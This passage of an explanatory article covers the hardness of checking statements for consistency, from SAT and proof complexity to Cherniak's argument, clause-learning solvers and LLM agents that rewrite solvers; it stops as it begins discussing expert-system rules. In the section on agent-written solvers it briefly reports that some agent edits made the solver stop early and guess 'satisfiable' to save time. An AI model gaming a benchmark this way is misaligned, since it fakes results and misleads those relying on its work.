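# Computational hardness and checking an AI system's knowledge for contradictions

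## Contradiction among many statements, and what makes checking hard

A set of statements is consistent if all of them can be true at once. Testing for consistency is an old task in logic, and it matters in artificial intelligence because a system that reasons from contradictory information can reach unreliable conclusions. Some AI systems store their knowledge as an explicit list of facts and rules. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, stores it in billions of numerical weights, and people learn what the model is committed to by asking it questions. Testing a long list of statements for consistency is a standard example of a computationally hard problem, which means that no known method is fast on every input. This hardness is the basis for an argument that no reasoner, human or machine, can guarantee the consistency of everything it believes. How far that argument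 goes depends on what "hard" means, which a very small example can help explain.

### Three people, two tables

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara will each sit at one of two tables, and consider three premises: Ann and Ben sit at different tables, Ben and Cara sit at different tables, and Ann and Cara sit at different tables. Any two of these can be true together. For instance, the first two are true if Ann and Cara sit at table 1 and Ben sits at table 2. But the three premises cannot all be true, because with three people and only two tables, at least two people must sit at the same table.

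Propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", is enough to express this. Let *a* stand for "Ann sits at table 1", so ¬*a* ("not *a*") means she sits at table 2, and let *b* and *c* stand for the same statement about Ben and Cara. A literal is a variable or its negation, and a clause is one or more literals joined by "or" (written ∨). Each premise becomes two clauses, one ruling out that both people sit at table 2 and one ruling out that both sit at table 1.

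| Premise | Clauses |
|---|---|
| Ann and Ben sit apart | (*a* ∨ *b*), (¬*a* ∨ ¬*b*) |
| Ben and Cara sit apart | (*b* ∨ *c*), (¬*b* ∨ ¬*c*) |
| Ann and Cara sit apart | (*a* ∨ *c*), (¬*a* ∨ ¬*c*) |

An assignment gives each variable the value true or false, so here each assignment is a seating plan. A set of clauses is consistent, or satisfiable, if at least one assignment makes every clause true. Each of the 2³ = 8 seating plans makes at least one of the six clauses false, so the set is inconsistent.

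It is also a minimal inconsistent set, which computer scientists also call a "minimal unsatisfiable subset" (MUS), meaning that the premises cannot all be true, but dropping any one of them leaves a consistent set. Any repair must remove at least one statement from each such set. *How Hard is it to Revise a Belief Base?* (Nebel, 1996) surveys the computational side of belief revision, the study of how to change one's beliefs when new information contradicts them. One way to add the new information is to find every minimal set of old beliefs that conflicts with it and remove one belief from each. Logic alone does not determine which belief to remove; the host, for example, could drop any of the three premises.

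A pairwise check, which compares statements two at a time, would pass the host's list. Checking three at a time would catch this contradiction but would miss the one in a larger dinner. Suppose eleven guests are seated at ten tables, and every two of them must sit at different tables. That makes 55 premises, one for each pair of guests, and they cannot all be true. Removing any one premise makes the other 54 consistent, because the pair it kept apart can then share a table. So checking the premises in groups of up to 54 would find no contradiction.

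Large contradictions of this shape also occur outside puzzles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) uses the example of the preface paradox, in which an author has researched every claim in a book and believes each one. The author also knows that any complex book contains mistakes, and so believes that at least one of the claims is false. If the book makes 300 claims, the author holds 301 beliefs that cannot all be true, though any 300 of them can be true together if the claims are independent of each other.

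### Why one contradiction matters

In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction, a principle logicians call explosion. Suppose the premises yield both *A* and ¬*A*. From *A* it follows that "*A* or *B*" is true, whatever *B* is. But ¬*A* rules out *A*, which leaves *B*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits William of Soissons with discovering this argument in the twelfth century.

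The host's premises contradict each other when taken together, even though none is the plain negation of another. If Ann is apart from Ben and Ben is apart from Cara, then with only two tables Ann and Cara must sit together, but the remaining premise is that they sit apart. The derivation can start from this contradiction, with "the restaurant is on fire" as *B*.

This is a serious defect in a program that answers questions by deduction from stored statements, because the program could derive both "yes" and "no" as answers to any question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such contradictions are common in practice because people make mistakes when they enter data and because databases combine several sources. Techniques for removing them apply only in limited circumstances and do not guarantee that what remains is consistent.

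People who believe a contradiction do not go on to believe everything. Niels Bohr's model of the atom had electrons circling the nucleus without radiating energy, while the electromagnetic theory he relied on implied that they must radiate. Physicists did not infer whatever they liked from the combination. Paraconsistent logics are formal systems that block explosion, so an inconsistent theory can still be informative. On this view, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic*, inconsistency is a structural feature of a theory, worth repair or further study, and differs from absurdity. That seems a fair description of how people reason with contradictory beliefs. But a paraconsistent logic only limits what follows from a contradiction, and finding out whether the stored statements contradict each other still requires checking them.

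### What "hard" means

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input. A problem counts as efficiently solvable if some method needs at most a polynomial number of steps, such as *n*² or *n*³ for an input of size *n*. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have such a method. To show how much worse a method that takes 2ⁿ steps is, Nebel imagines that computers become a million times faster. A method that takes *n*² steps could then handle inputs a thousand times as large in the same time, but the 2ⁿ method could handle inputs larger by only about 20, because each extra unit doubles the work and twenty doublings multiply it by about a million.

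The class NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates, which are evidence that anyone can check in a polynomial number of steps. Satisfiability of propositional clauses is in NP, with the satisfying assignment as the certificate. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it efficiently. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists. Whether one exists is the open question of whether P equals NP.

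Satisfiability is central because every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, as Cook proved in *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (1971). Cook took an arbitrary problem in NP and a simple computing machine that solves it by guessing as it goes, and described the machine's run in propositional clauses. Each variable stands for one fact about the run at a given step: that a given square of the machine's tape holds a given symbol, that the machine is in a given internal state, or that it is reading a given square. The clauses are all true only if the run begins with the right input, follows the machine's rules at every step and ends in "accept". An assignment that satisfies them describes a successful run, so the clauses are consistent exactly when the answer to the original problem is "yes". Scheduling, routing and many other problems that look nothing like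 logic can thus be turned into questions of whether a list of statements is consistent.

Cook stated the theorem for tautologies, formulas that are true under every assignment. This is equivalent to stating it for satisfiability, because a formula is a tautology exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable. He gave no lower bound on the time the problem requires. The evidence that the problem is hard was, and still is, that so many apparently hard problems reduce to it.

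Hardness in this sense also describes the worst case, the most difficult input of each size. Nebel warns that the line between polynomial and exponential time is a mathematical abstraction, useful only if the polynomials' exponents are small and hard inputs come up often enough. In 1996 he thought experience supported both assumptions for most natural problems, though practical solvers now often do far better than the worst case suggests.

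### Consistent sets have short certificates, inconsistent ones may not

If someone claims that a list of statements is consistent and offers an assignment as evidence, a sceptic can check the claim in one pass through the list, working out whether each statement is true under that assignment. The check is quick even if finding the assignment took a week.

Showing that the list is inconsistent means showing that every assignment makes at least one statement false, so no single assignment is enough. A table with a row for every assignment would prove it, but the table doubles in length with each new variable, so the question is how short a proof can be. Recognising inconsistent sets is a problem in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. Most researchers believe that NP and coNP are different, but this is also unproved.

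In *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems*, Cook and Reckhow (1979) defined a proof system as any format in which a program can check proofs in polynomial time. They observed that NP equals coNP if and only if at least one such system has a short proof of every tautology, where "short" means that the proof's length is polynomial in the length of the formula. Refuting a set of statements is the same as proving the negation of their conjunction, so unless NP equals coNP, no proof system has short refutations of all inconsistent sets. The smallest upper bound Cook and Reckhow knew for proof length was exponential in every system, and they conjectured that no conventional system has short proofs of every tautology.

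The premises about eleven guests and ten tables contradict the pigeonhole principle, which states that *n* + 1 objects cannot each have one of *n* places to themselves. Anyone who can count can refute those premises in one line. A proof system that works only by combining clauses has no such shortcut, and Krajíček, in *The Cook-Reckhow definition*, calls the principle the prime example of a tautology that is hard to prove in weaker systems. Cook and Reckhow used it to illustrate the benefit of letting a system introduce abbreviations for formulas, which can keep the lines of a proof from growing exponentially. A set of statements that is very laborious to refute in one system may therefore be easy to refute in another.

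Many inconsistent sets have short refutations. If two statements in a list directly contradict each other, for example, those two are enough to show that the whole list is inconsistent. But no one knows a format that guarantees a short refutation for every inconsistent set, whereas every consistent set can be shown to be consistent by giving an assignment that makes all its statements true.

### Counting subsets is the wrong explanation

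People sometimes explain the difficulty by counting combinations. A thousand statements form 499,500 pairs, about 166 million triples, and roughly 10³⁰¹ subsets in total. They argue that any of these subsets could contain a contradiction, and that nobody could check them all.

The numbers are right, but they don't explain why checking is hard. If one assignment makes all thousand statements true, it makes the statements in every subset true. Confirming this takes a thousand evaluations, one per statement, with no need to check subsets separately. Comparing the statements two at a time takes 499,500 comparisons, and even if every pair is consistent, that doesn't show that all thousand can be true together, as the single assignment does.

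The number of subsets also can't explain why checking is hard. A thousand simple statements have as many subsets as a thousand complicated ones, yet for some kinds of simple statement a computer can check the whole list almost instantly. When checking is hard, the difficulty lies in finding an assignment that makes every statement true among exponentially many, or proving that none exists, when there is no shortcut. Whether there is a shortcut depends on the language the statements are written in.

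### The language of the premises

The host's clauses are easy to check because each has only two literals. Cook had already noted that such clauses can be handled in polynomial time. Aspvall, Plass and Tarjan (1979), in *A Linear-Time Algorithm for Testing the Truth of Certain Quantified Boolean Formulas*, gave a simple method whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the input.

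Their method reads each clause as a pair of implications. If (*u* ∨ *v*) is true, then *v* must be true whenever *u* is false, and *u* must be true whenever *v* is false. Draw a point for every literal and an arrow for every implication. The clauses are inconsistent exactly when some variable and its negation lie on a common loop, so that each can be reached from the other by following arrows. The seating clauses produce this loop:

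*a* → ¬*b* → *c* → ¬*a* → *b* → ¬*c* → *a*

If Ann is at table 1, then Ben is at table 2, so Cara is at table 1, so Ann is at table 2. If Ann is at table 2, the same reasoning puts her at table 1. This loop is a short proof that the statements are inconsistent. When there is no such loop, the algorithm produces a satisfying assignment. So for two-literal clauses, both answers have short certificates, and the asymmetry described above disappears.

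The problem becomes NP-complete when clauses can have three literals. Three literals are enough to express clauses of any length, because a longer clause can be split by adding a new variable. For example, (*w* ∨ *x* ∨ *y* ∨ *z*) can be replaced by (*w* ∨ *x* ∨ *p*) and (¬*p* ∨ *y* ∨ *z*). Some value of *p* makes both true exactly when the original clause is true. Cook used a version of this step in 1971. The step can't reduce three-literal clauses to two literals, because splitting (*x* ∨ *y* ∨ *z*) in the same way yields (*x* ∨ *y* ∨ *p*) and (¬*p* ∨ *z*), and the first still has three.

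Long clauses can also be easy to check if they have the right form. A Horn clause has at most one positive literal, meaning one without a "not". TU Munich's *Horn Formulas*, a set of lecture slides, sorts these clauses into facts ("*A*"), rules ("if *A* and *B*, then *C*") and goals ("*A* and *B* cannot both be true"). For example, an office might have four premises: the form is signed, the form came back, every signed form is valid, and no valid form comes back. The check starts from the facts and applies rules until nothing new follows. Here "signed" gives "valid", and "valid" together with "came back" violates the last premise, so the set is inconsistent. If there had been no violation, making the facts and everything derived from them true, and everything else false, would have satisfied all the premises. With sensible bookkeeping, the check takes linear time, even when rules have dozens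 of conditions. Horn clauses cannot express an open choice, such as "Ann or Ben is at table 1", and the host's list contains three clauses of that kind.

First-order logic adds "for every", "there is" and relations between things to propositional logic. Consistency in this language is undecidable, which means that no program can take any set of first-order premises and always stop with the right answer. The proof again translates machines into formulas. Cook outlines how to construct, for any machine, a first-order formula that is satisfiable exactly when the machine runs forever, and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no program can decide in general whether a machine runs forever.

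A program can still detect any inconsistency in first-order premises. Herbrand's theorem guarantees that if the premises are inconsistent, some finite collection of their particular instances is already inconsistent in the propositional sense. A program can therefore list the instances and test the collection as it grows. It will stop if the premises are inconsistent. If they are consistent, it will run forever, and no computable formula gives in advance how long to wait before giving up. This is the reverse of the propositional case, since inconsistency always has a finite proof, though perhaps a gigantic one, while consistency may never be confirmed.

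A search for a contradiction or a finite example can go on forever. Suppose that in some company everyone is outranked by somebody, whoever outranks your superior also outranks you, and nobody outranks themselves. No finite company fits, because a chain of superiors would have to loop back, and someone would then outrank themselves. Trying companies of 10, 100 and 1000 people will therefore never succeed. Looking for a contradiction will also fail, because the whole numbers satisfy all three premises if larger numbers outrank smaller ones. A person can see this quickly, but no general procedure finds such an example every time one exists. Gödel's second theorem adds a further limit for theories that include enough arithmetic.

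### What a check needs to begin with

So far, the premises have been given as a list. With a real body of knowledge, before asking how long a check would take, we need to know what the premises are, who lists them, and what we could conclude if the check found no contradiction.

They apply to some extent even in the dinner example. The host wrote down three premises, but giving each guest a single true-or-false variable adds the assumption that there are exactly two tables and that everyone sits at one of them. With a third table, the host's list is consistent. If the host keeps two tables and drops the premise about Ann and Cara, a solver will return a seating plan, which proves that the two remaining premises can be true together. It does not prove that they are true, or that the host remembered to write down a promise made to Ben last week. A language model doesn't even come with a list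 of premises, so somebody has to choose what to ask it before there is anything to check.

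## A list of beliefs: truth tables and SAT solvers

The simplest case is a reasoner whose beliefs are already listed as statements in propositional logic. The premises are known, so the only obstacle is the amount of computation needed to check them for contradictions. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak used this case in a 1984 paper, and again in his book *Minimal Rationality* (1986), to argue that philosophers were demanding the impossible of rational agents. His argument uses a calculation about truth tables, which have one line for every assignment of true and false.

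### The fastest possible truth table

Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, imagined an ideal computer that checks one line of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton. He gave it the whole history of the universe to work in, which he put at 20 billion years, and worked out how many lines it could check:

2 × 10¹⁰ years × 365 days × 24 hours × 60 minutes × 60 seconds × 2.9 × 10²³ cycles per second < 2 × 10⁴¹ cycles

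A set of beliefs built from *n* logically independent propositions has a truth table with 2ⁿ lines. For 138 propositions, that is more than 3 × 10⁴¹ lines, so a machine that started checking them at the big bang would still be working today.

The arithmetic is correct. The product on the left is about 1.83 × 10⁴¹, so a table for 137 propositions, with 1.74 × 10⁴¹ lines, fits within the limit, while a table for 138 has 3.48 × 10⁴¹ lines, almost twice too many. Cherniak gives the length of a cycle as 2.9 × 10⁻²³ seconds, which does not match the article's other figures, since light crosses a proton of the size he assumes in about 3.3 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds. The total uses the right rate, so this error does not affect it. With today's estimate of 13.8 billion years for the age of the universe, the machine would manage 136 propositions instead of 137.

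Corrections like these change the answer very little because each extra proposition doubles the number of lines in the table. A bigger computer doesn't help much either, for the same reason. If every atom in the observable universe (roughly 10⁸⁰) were one of Cherniak's machines, and they split the lines between them, they could finish a table for 402 propositions.

People seem to believe far more than 402 things. Cherniak guessed that a human mind holds about three million items, though he said the figure might be off by a couple of orders of magnitude. He allowed 100,000 entries for words and concepts, 100,000 for general knowledge, 100,000 for goals and two million for memories of particular events, with perceptual categories and motor skills making up the rest. Many of these items are not propositions. But if the general knowledge alone amounted to 100,000 independent propositions, the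 number of lines in its truth table would have about 30,000 digits.

### What Cherniak concludes about rationality

Cherniak objected that standard models of rationality require the agent to be a perfect logician, able to determine whether any given sentence follows from any given premises. No program can do this for first-order logic. Cherniak was surprised to find no earlier discussion of whether the ideal agent would have to do something that no algorithm can do.

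Cherniak used the truth-table calculation to make a similar point about a problem that a program can solve in principle. W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson had held that interpreting other people requires charity, which includes treating their beliefs as consistent. Cherniak considered a strong version of this principle, in which an agent stays perfectly consistent apart from confusions it could correct, and asked how much computation that would take. He thought philosophers had overlooked the amount of computation because they worked with small examples and assumed that a full-sized mind would differ only in size.

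In *Minimal Rationality* he proposed a weaker standard of rationality rather than concluding that people are irrational. Under this standard, a rational agent makes some of the sound inferences that would serve its goals and removes some of the inconsistencies that arise among its beliefs. An agent that insisted on a complete check might never do anything else. In the 1988 article he expected the mind's program to be "quick-and-dirty", meaning fast enough to use but formally incorrect or incomplete.

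The word "some" leaves open which inferences a rational creature must be able to make. If any particular inference can be too hard for some creature, there may be none that every rational creature must be able to make. *The Universality of Logic* argues instead that every rational creature has certain logical abilities, so a theory on which a creature cannot have them is not describing a rational creature. Inferring "it is raining" from "it is raining and cold" is a plausible candidate, since someone who could never do this would hardly understand "and". But this reply only sets a minimum. A creature can have all the elementary abilities and still be unable to search a long list for a contradiction.

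### Logics of limited belief

Logicians have tried to state more exactly which consequences we can expect an agent to see. In 1984 the computer scientist Hector Levesque distinguished explicit beliefs, which an agent holds, from implicit beliefs, which are everything that follows from the explicit ones in classical logic. He evaluated explicit beliefs in "situations", which, unlike the lines of a truth table, can make a statement both true and false, or neither.

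For clauses, this means that an agent who explicitly believes a list of them also believes any clause that contains all the literals of one on the list. For example, someone who believes that Ann or Ben is at table 1 also believes that Ann, Ben or Cara is. A program can decide in polynomial time whether one list of clauses follows from another in this sense, because it only has to compare clauses. If the beliefs can be formulas of any shape, the problem is coNP-complete, as hard as the corresponding problem in classical logic.

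The logic gains this speed by giving up even simple inferences. Suppose an agent believes "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the street is wet". The second belief is the clause (¬*rain* ∨ *wet*). The one-literal clause (*wet*) contains neither that clause nor (*rain*), so the agent need not believe that the street is wet, though most people would expect a reasoner to conclude it. The logic also doesn't detect contradictions, because a situation can make a statement both true and false. The host with two tables could explicitly believe all three premises, and the logic wouldn't require any correction.

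Later logics let the agent do a fixed amount of work. Yongmei Liu, Gerhard Lakemeyer and Levesque published one in 2004, and Marcello D'Agostino and colleagues developed a related family, the depth-bounded Boolean logics. They differ in detail, but all grade consequences by how many nested suppositions the agent needs. At level 0 the agent uses only unit propagation, which infers that the remaining literal in a clause is true when all the others are false. Each further level allows one more nested supposition, of the form "suppose Ann is at table 1; now suppose she is not".

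At level 0, propagation finds no contradiction in the host's list, because every clause has two open literals and propagation cannot start. One supposition is enough to find the contradiction. If Ann is at table 1, Ben and Cara must both be at table 2, and if Ann is at table 2, they must both be at table 1. Both outcomes contradict the premises. The list of eleven guests and ten tables requires at least nine nested suppositions, because seating one guest removes only one table from the others' choices, and propagation does not reach a contradiction until two guests and one table remain.

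For each supposition, an agent picks one of *n* variables and considers both the case where it is true and the case where it is false, so *k* nested suppositions take at most about (2*n*)ᵏ rounds of propagation, which is polynomial in *n* for any fixed *k*. With a thousand variables, three nested suppositions take up to 8 billion rounds, which a computer can manage, but nine take up to about 5 × 10²⁹, which it can't. Every classical consequence can be derived with enough nested suppositions, but no fixed number is enough for all of them.

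These logics give Cherniak's "some" a precise meaning, but they don't settle which level to require. They also change only what we can blame an agent for. A host who misses the problem with eleven guests may have reasoned as well as anyone could ask, but the guests still can't be seated.

### How clause learning works

Another reply to Cherniak is that a truth table is about the slowest way to test a list for consistency. His calculation also counts propositions without considering how the beliefs connect them. If someone's beliefs are 138 independent propositions, a program can show that the list is consistent in one pass by assigning "true" to each of them. A search is necessary only when compound beliefs, such as "if *A* then not *B*", connect the propositions, and even then a program can usually skip most of the table.

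The programs that do this are called SAT solvers, and most modern ones use a method called conflict-driven clause learning. Biere (2023) lists Grasp, from 1997, and Chaff, from 2001, as the seminal solvers of this kind. To illustrate the method with a small example, five colleagues may or may not come to a meeting, and each is represented by a letter that is true if that person comes.

| | Premise | Clause |
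|---|---|---|
| 1 | If Priya and Rosa come, so does Sam | (¬*p* ∨ ¬*r* ∨ *s*) |
| 2 | If Priya and Sam come, so does Tom | (¬*p* ∨ ¬*s* ∨ *t*) |
| 3 | Sam and Tom do not both come | (¬*s* ∨ ¬*t*) |
| 4 | Rosa or Tom comes | (*r* ∨ *t*) |
| 5 | If Tom comes without Sam, Quentin comes | (*q* ∨ *s* ∨ ¬*t*) |

The truth table has 32 lines. A solver might proceed like this:

1. It decides, as a guess, that Priya comes. Nothing follows yet, so it guesses that Quentin comes. Nothing follows from that either, and it guesses that Rosa comes.
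2. It propagates. Clause 1 now requires Sam to come, and clause 2 then requires Tom to come.
3. It meets a conflict, because clause 3 does not allow both Sam and Tom.
4. It works out the cause and learns a clause. Clause 3 is false because Sam and Tom both come, and Tom comes because of clause 2. Combining the two clauses removes Tom and leaves (¬*p* ∨ ¬*s*): Priya and Sam cannot both come. The solver adds this to the list as clause 6.
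5. It jumps back. The new clause involves Priya but not Quentin, so the solver cancels its guesses about both Rosa and Quentin and keeps only the guess that Priya comes.

From there, propagation determines who else comes. Priya comes, so by clause 6 Sam does not. Then Rosa does not come by clause 1, Tom comes by clause 4, and Quentin comes by clause 5. This assignment makes all the clauses true, so the premises are consistent.

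An older kind of solver would have undone only the last guess, about Rosa. That would have worked here, but in a larger problem it could hit the same conflict between Priya and Sam thousands of times, once for each combination of guesses about people who don't affect it. The learned clause prevents this by ruling out every line of the table on which Priya and Sam both come, which is 8 of the 32. With 138 variables, a two-literal clause also rules out a quarter of the table, which is 2¹³⁶ lines.

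The step that produced clause 6 used resolution, the rule for inferring (*X* ∨ *Y*) from (*X* ∨ *v*) and (*Y* ∨ ¬*v*). If a list is inconsistent, the solver will, given enough time, reach a conflict that depends on no guesses. The clauses it learned along the way then form a refutation, which a separate program can check clause by clause. The SAT Competition is an annual contest, and its *Competition Tracks* requires solvers in the 2026 main track to supply certificates for both "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable" answers. Each solver has 5,000 seconds per problem.

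The contest results also give an idea of how much extra hardware helps. According to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by a research group that took part, the winner of the main track solved 276 problems. The winner of a track for 32 processor cores solved 300 with up to 1,000 seconds per problem, and the same solver on 800 cores solved 301 with up to 200 seconds per problem. The 800-core machine had 32 times as much processor time per problem as the main-track solvers and solved 25 more problems than the main-track winner.

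### Colouring the whole numbers

Solvers have settled questions with far more than 138 variables. Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of the smaller two add up to the square of the largest, as with 3, 4 and 5. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether one can colour every whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Each number becomes a variable, and each triple becomes two clauses, one to exclude three reds and one to exclude three blues.

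Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed in 2016 that such a colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to colour the larger set, a number with 2,356 digits. The researchers split the problem into about a million smaller ones, which they gave to a clause-learning solver. The whole computation took around two days on 800 processor cores.

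In practice, certifying that a list is inconsistent can take far more data than certifying that one is consistent. A colouring up to 7,824 needs one bit per number, or 978 bytes. The proof that no colouring reaches 7,825 took up about 200 terabytes, some 200 billion times as much. Nobody has shown that the proof has to be this long, so someone may yet find a short one.

### Eleven guests again

Much smaller lists can be hard for clause learning. Putting the eleven guests and ten tables into clauses takes 110 variables, one for each guest at each table. Eleven clauses require every guest to have a table, and 550 more prevent any two guests from sharing one. Cherniak's machine would finish the truth table in about 140 years. The difficulty is that the work grows exponentially with the number of guests and tables, for clause learning as well as for the truth table.

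Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of any resolution refutation of these clauses grows at least exponentially with the number of tables (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Computational Complexity Theory*). This result doesn't depend on whether P equals NP. It applies to every solver that reasons only by resolution, however it chooses its guesses, because a fast run would produce a short refutation, and none exists.

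A counting argument avoids the problem. Each of the 110 pairs of a guest and a table gets a 1 if the guest sits at that table and a 0 otherwise. The sum of these numbers must be at least 11 because every guest has a table, and at most 10 because no table has more than one guest, which is a contradiction. A clause can only list particular guests at particular tables, and cannot express a sum compactly. Samuel Buss showed in 1987 that the ordinary proof systems of logic textbooks, which can work with more complicated formulas, have polynomial-length proofs that such seatings are impossible. Haken's result is therefore a limit on one way of reasoning, and does not apply to a reasoner that can count.

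### Random clauses

Seating puzzles of this kind are artificial. To test whether hard lists are rare, researchers have used random 3-SAT, where they generate each clause by picking three variables at random and negating each with probability one half. Almost every large random list is consistent if it has fewer than about 4.27 clauses per variable, and inconsistent if it has more. The lists that take solvers longest are close to this ratio.

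A simple calculation shows why there should be a changeover. A random clause of three literals is false on one assignment in eight. With *n* variables and α*n* clauses, the average number of satisfying assignments is 2ⁿ × (7/8)^(α*n*), which falls below 1 when α passes 5.19. Beyond that point most large lists must be inconsistent. The actual changeover comes earlier because a few lists with very many satisfying assignments keep the average up after most lists have none. Methods from statistical physics give a value of about 4.27 for the changeover, which agrees with experiments, though nobody has proved it for three-literal clauses.

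Almost any sequence of guesses leads to a satisfying assignment when there are few clauses, while guesses run into conflicts early when there are very many. Near the changeover, the solver can make many guesses before a conflict shows that one was wrong. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) found that a clause-learning solver's work peaked near 4.26 clauses per variable, as expected, but the language models it tested showed no such pattern.

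Lists to the right of the peak are easier than those at the peak, but still hard. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that random lists with a fixed, sufficiently high ratio of clauses to variables almost always need exponentially long resolution refutations. Hardness for resolution is therefore typical of at least one natural kind of list, though it may not be typical of the lists people want to check.

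### Why industrial problems are easier

Problems from industry are often much larger than random ones and much easier for their size. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) notes that modern solvers can handle instances with millions of variables and clauses. Engineers use these solvers to verify software, check that two circuits behave alike, and work out which versions of software packages are compatible.

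These lists have structure that random lists lack. In many of them, the variables fall into communities, with most clauses connecting variables in the same community. Some have a small "backdoor", a set of variables whose values, once fixed, leave a problem that a fast method can solve. If the backdoor has 20 variables, a solver given those variables could solve the problem by trying all million or so combinations of their values. Clause learning may exploit such structure without having it specified in advance, since it keeps returning to the variables that cause conflicts.

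This is only a partial explanation. Theorists have constructed lists with strong community structure that are still hard, and no known measure reliably separates the easy industrial lists from the hard ones. A short refutation doesn't guarantee that a list is easy either, because a solver still has to find it. Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved in 2019 that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can find reasonably short resolution refutations whenever they exist. There may also be a selection effect, because engineers who find that a solver fails on their problem tend to rewrite the problem or stop using the solver.

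It is unclear which kind of list a person's beliefs resemble, because nobody has a written list of one person's beliefs to examine. Many beliefs have nothing to do with each other, which can make checking them much easier. If a thousand propositions fall into a hundred groups of ten, with no belief connecting different groups, then a hundred truth tables of 1,024 lines each are enough, and any computer can check all 102,400 lines almost instantly. The number of beliefs a person has therefore does not by itself show that checking them would be hard. But general beliefs, such as the author's belief in the preface paradox that the book contains a mistake, connect many groups together.

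### Solvers rewritten by language models

Solver performance depends heavily on heuristics, the rules of thumb for choosing guesses and discarding learned clauses. Researchers have begun to use language models to improve these heuristics. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which the model proposes a change to the program, the system compiles the program and runs it on sample problems, and the results guide the next proposal. AutoSAT, a system by Sun and colleagues, applied this loop to the heuristics of a clause-learning solver. It beat MiniSat, a widely used older solver, on 12 of 19 datasets, and the state-of-the-art solver Kissat on 4.

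*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) went further with SATLUTION, a system in which agents built on Anthropic's Claude models edited entire solvers. The agents started from five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition and made 70 rounds of changes. Every new version had to run without crashing on 115 small formulas and then give correct answers, with certificates, on a larger set. Versions that passed both tests then ran on the 400 problems from the 2024 competition, and the results guided the next round.

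The researchers then tried the solvers on the 2025 problems, which the agents had not seen. The three best solved 347, 345 and 344 of them, while the top two entrants of 2025 solved 334 and 331. The researchers ran these tests on their own machines, where the two entrants did somewhat better than in the official contest. Yu and colleagues credit the 2025 winner to human designers, but according to Green and colleagues, its developers had also used language models to optimise it, so the comparison is partly between two products of the same technique.

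The agents needed strict rules. In an early 20-round trial without such rules, 7 rounds failed and 8 produced much slower solvers. Some of the changes made the solver stop early and predict that a formula was satisfiable, which saves time but does not establish consistency.

Green and colleagues had an agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in a coding tool, write solvers from scratch for each of 189 families of formulas. A family consists of formulas from the same source, such as one verification tool or one kind of puzzle. The agent saw 80% of the formulas in each family, and the researchers tested the solvers on the rest. A run cost $37 on average and took an hour and a half. Counting the time to check the certificates, the agent's solvers were on average about five times as fast as whichever of four competition-winning solvers did best on each family. On 14% of families they were at least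 a hundred times as fast.

The specialists often reconstructed the original problem from the clauses and solved that instead, which accounted for much of the gain. One of them recognises formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and refutes them by counting rooks and rows, much like the argument about guests and tables. Clause learning can also need exponentially long refutations for XOR constraints, which fix whether an odd or an even number of certain variables are true. Gauss-Jordan elimination, a standard method for solving linear equations, handles these constraints in polynomial time. Green and colleagues found no new algorithms among the specialists. The agents had selected known methods from the literature and implemented them well.

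A specialist can fail badly on formulas unlike those the agent that wrote it has seen. In one family of colouring problems, the test set happened to include a formula with renamed variables and reordered clauses, and the agent had seen no such example. The specialist scored 10,000 times worse than the ordinary solvers, but it beat them once the researchers removed that formula. Another solver dropped minus signs when a very long line crossed the edge of its memory buffer, and the certificate checker rejected its answer. The checker lets people use such programs without trusting the agent that wrote them.

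A general-purpose solver assembled from more than a hundred prototype specialists won what Green and colleagues call the SAT track of the 2026 competition. They presumably mean the ranking for satisfiable formulas, since a different solver, satsuma-iter+kissat, won the main track overall. Similar work has begun on SMT solvers, which extend SAT solvers with arithmetic and other theories. In *LLM2SMT* (2026), an agent wrote a complete solver that comes close to established ones on a single theory, though it needed a lot of human guidance to produce proofs. *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers* (2026) reports gains from letting agents choose an existing solver's settings.

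These gains do not improve the worst case. Haken's bound still applies to any solver that uses only resolution, however good its heuristics. A specialized solver that counts can get past the bound on seating problems, but it relies on a shortcut that other lists may not have. If a solver were fast on every list, P would equal NP, and none of these researchers claims to have such a solver.

A reasoner with one body of beliefs to maintain may not need such a solver. In simulations by Green and colleagues, building a specialized solver was the best strategy for most families of formulas once there were more than 2,000 formulas to solve. Someone who rechecked a list after every new belief would soon pass that number, and each list would be nearly the same as the last. Nobody has tested whether lists of beliefs have enough structure for a specialized solver to exploit.

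## Hand-built knowledge bases

Since the 1970s, engineers have written long lists of facts and rules for computer programs to reason with. The early ones were for expert systems, which apply hundreds of if-then rules to give advice in a narrow field, such as medical diagnosis. Later knowledge bases grew to tens of thousands of logical statements, and in one case to more than a billion simple ones. Anyone can read the premises in these collections, and their builders kept finding contradictions. Some builders restricted the language the statements were written in so that a complete check was feasible. Others kept a richer language and either accepted an incomplete check or stopped requiring the whole collection to be consistent.

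### Rules that conflict only for some patients

HEPAR was an expert system for diagnosing diseases of the liver and bile ducts, with over 400 rules. Bezem, in *Consistency of Rule-based Expert Systems*, gives three of them, which in plain English are:

- If the patient complains of colicky pain, the pain is colicky.
- If the patient has abdominal pain and the pain is continuous, it is not colicky.
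- If the patient complains of abdominal pain or has colicky pain, the patient has abdominal pain.

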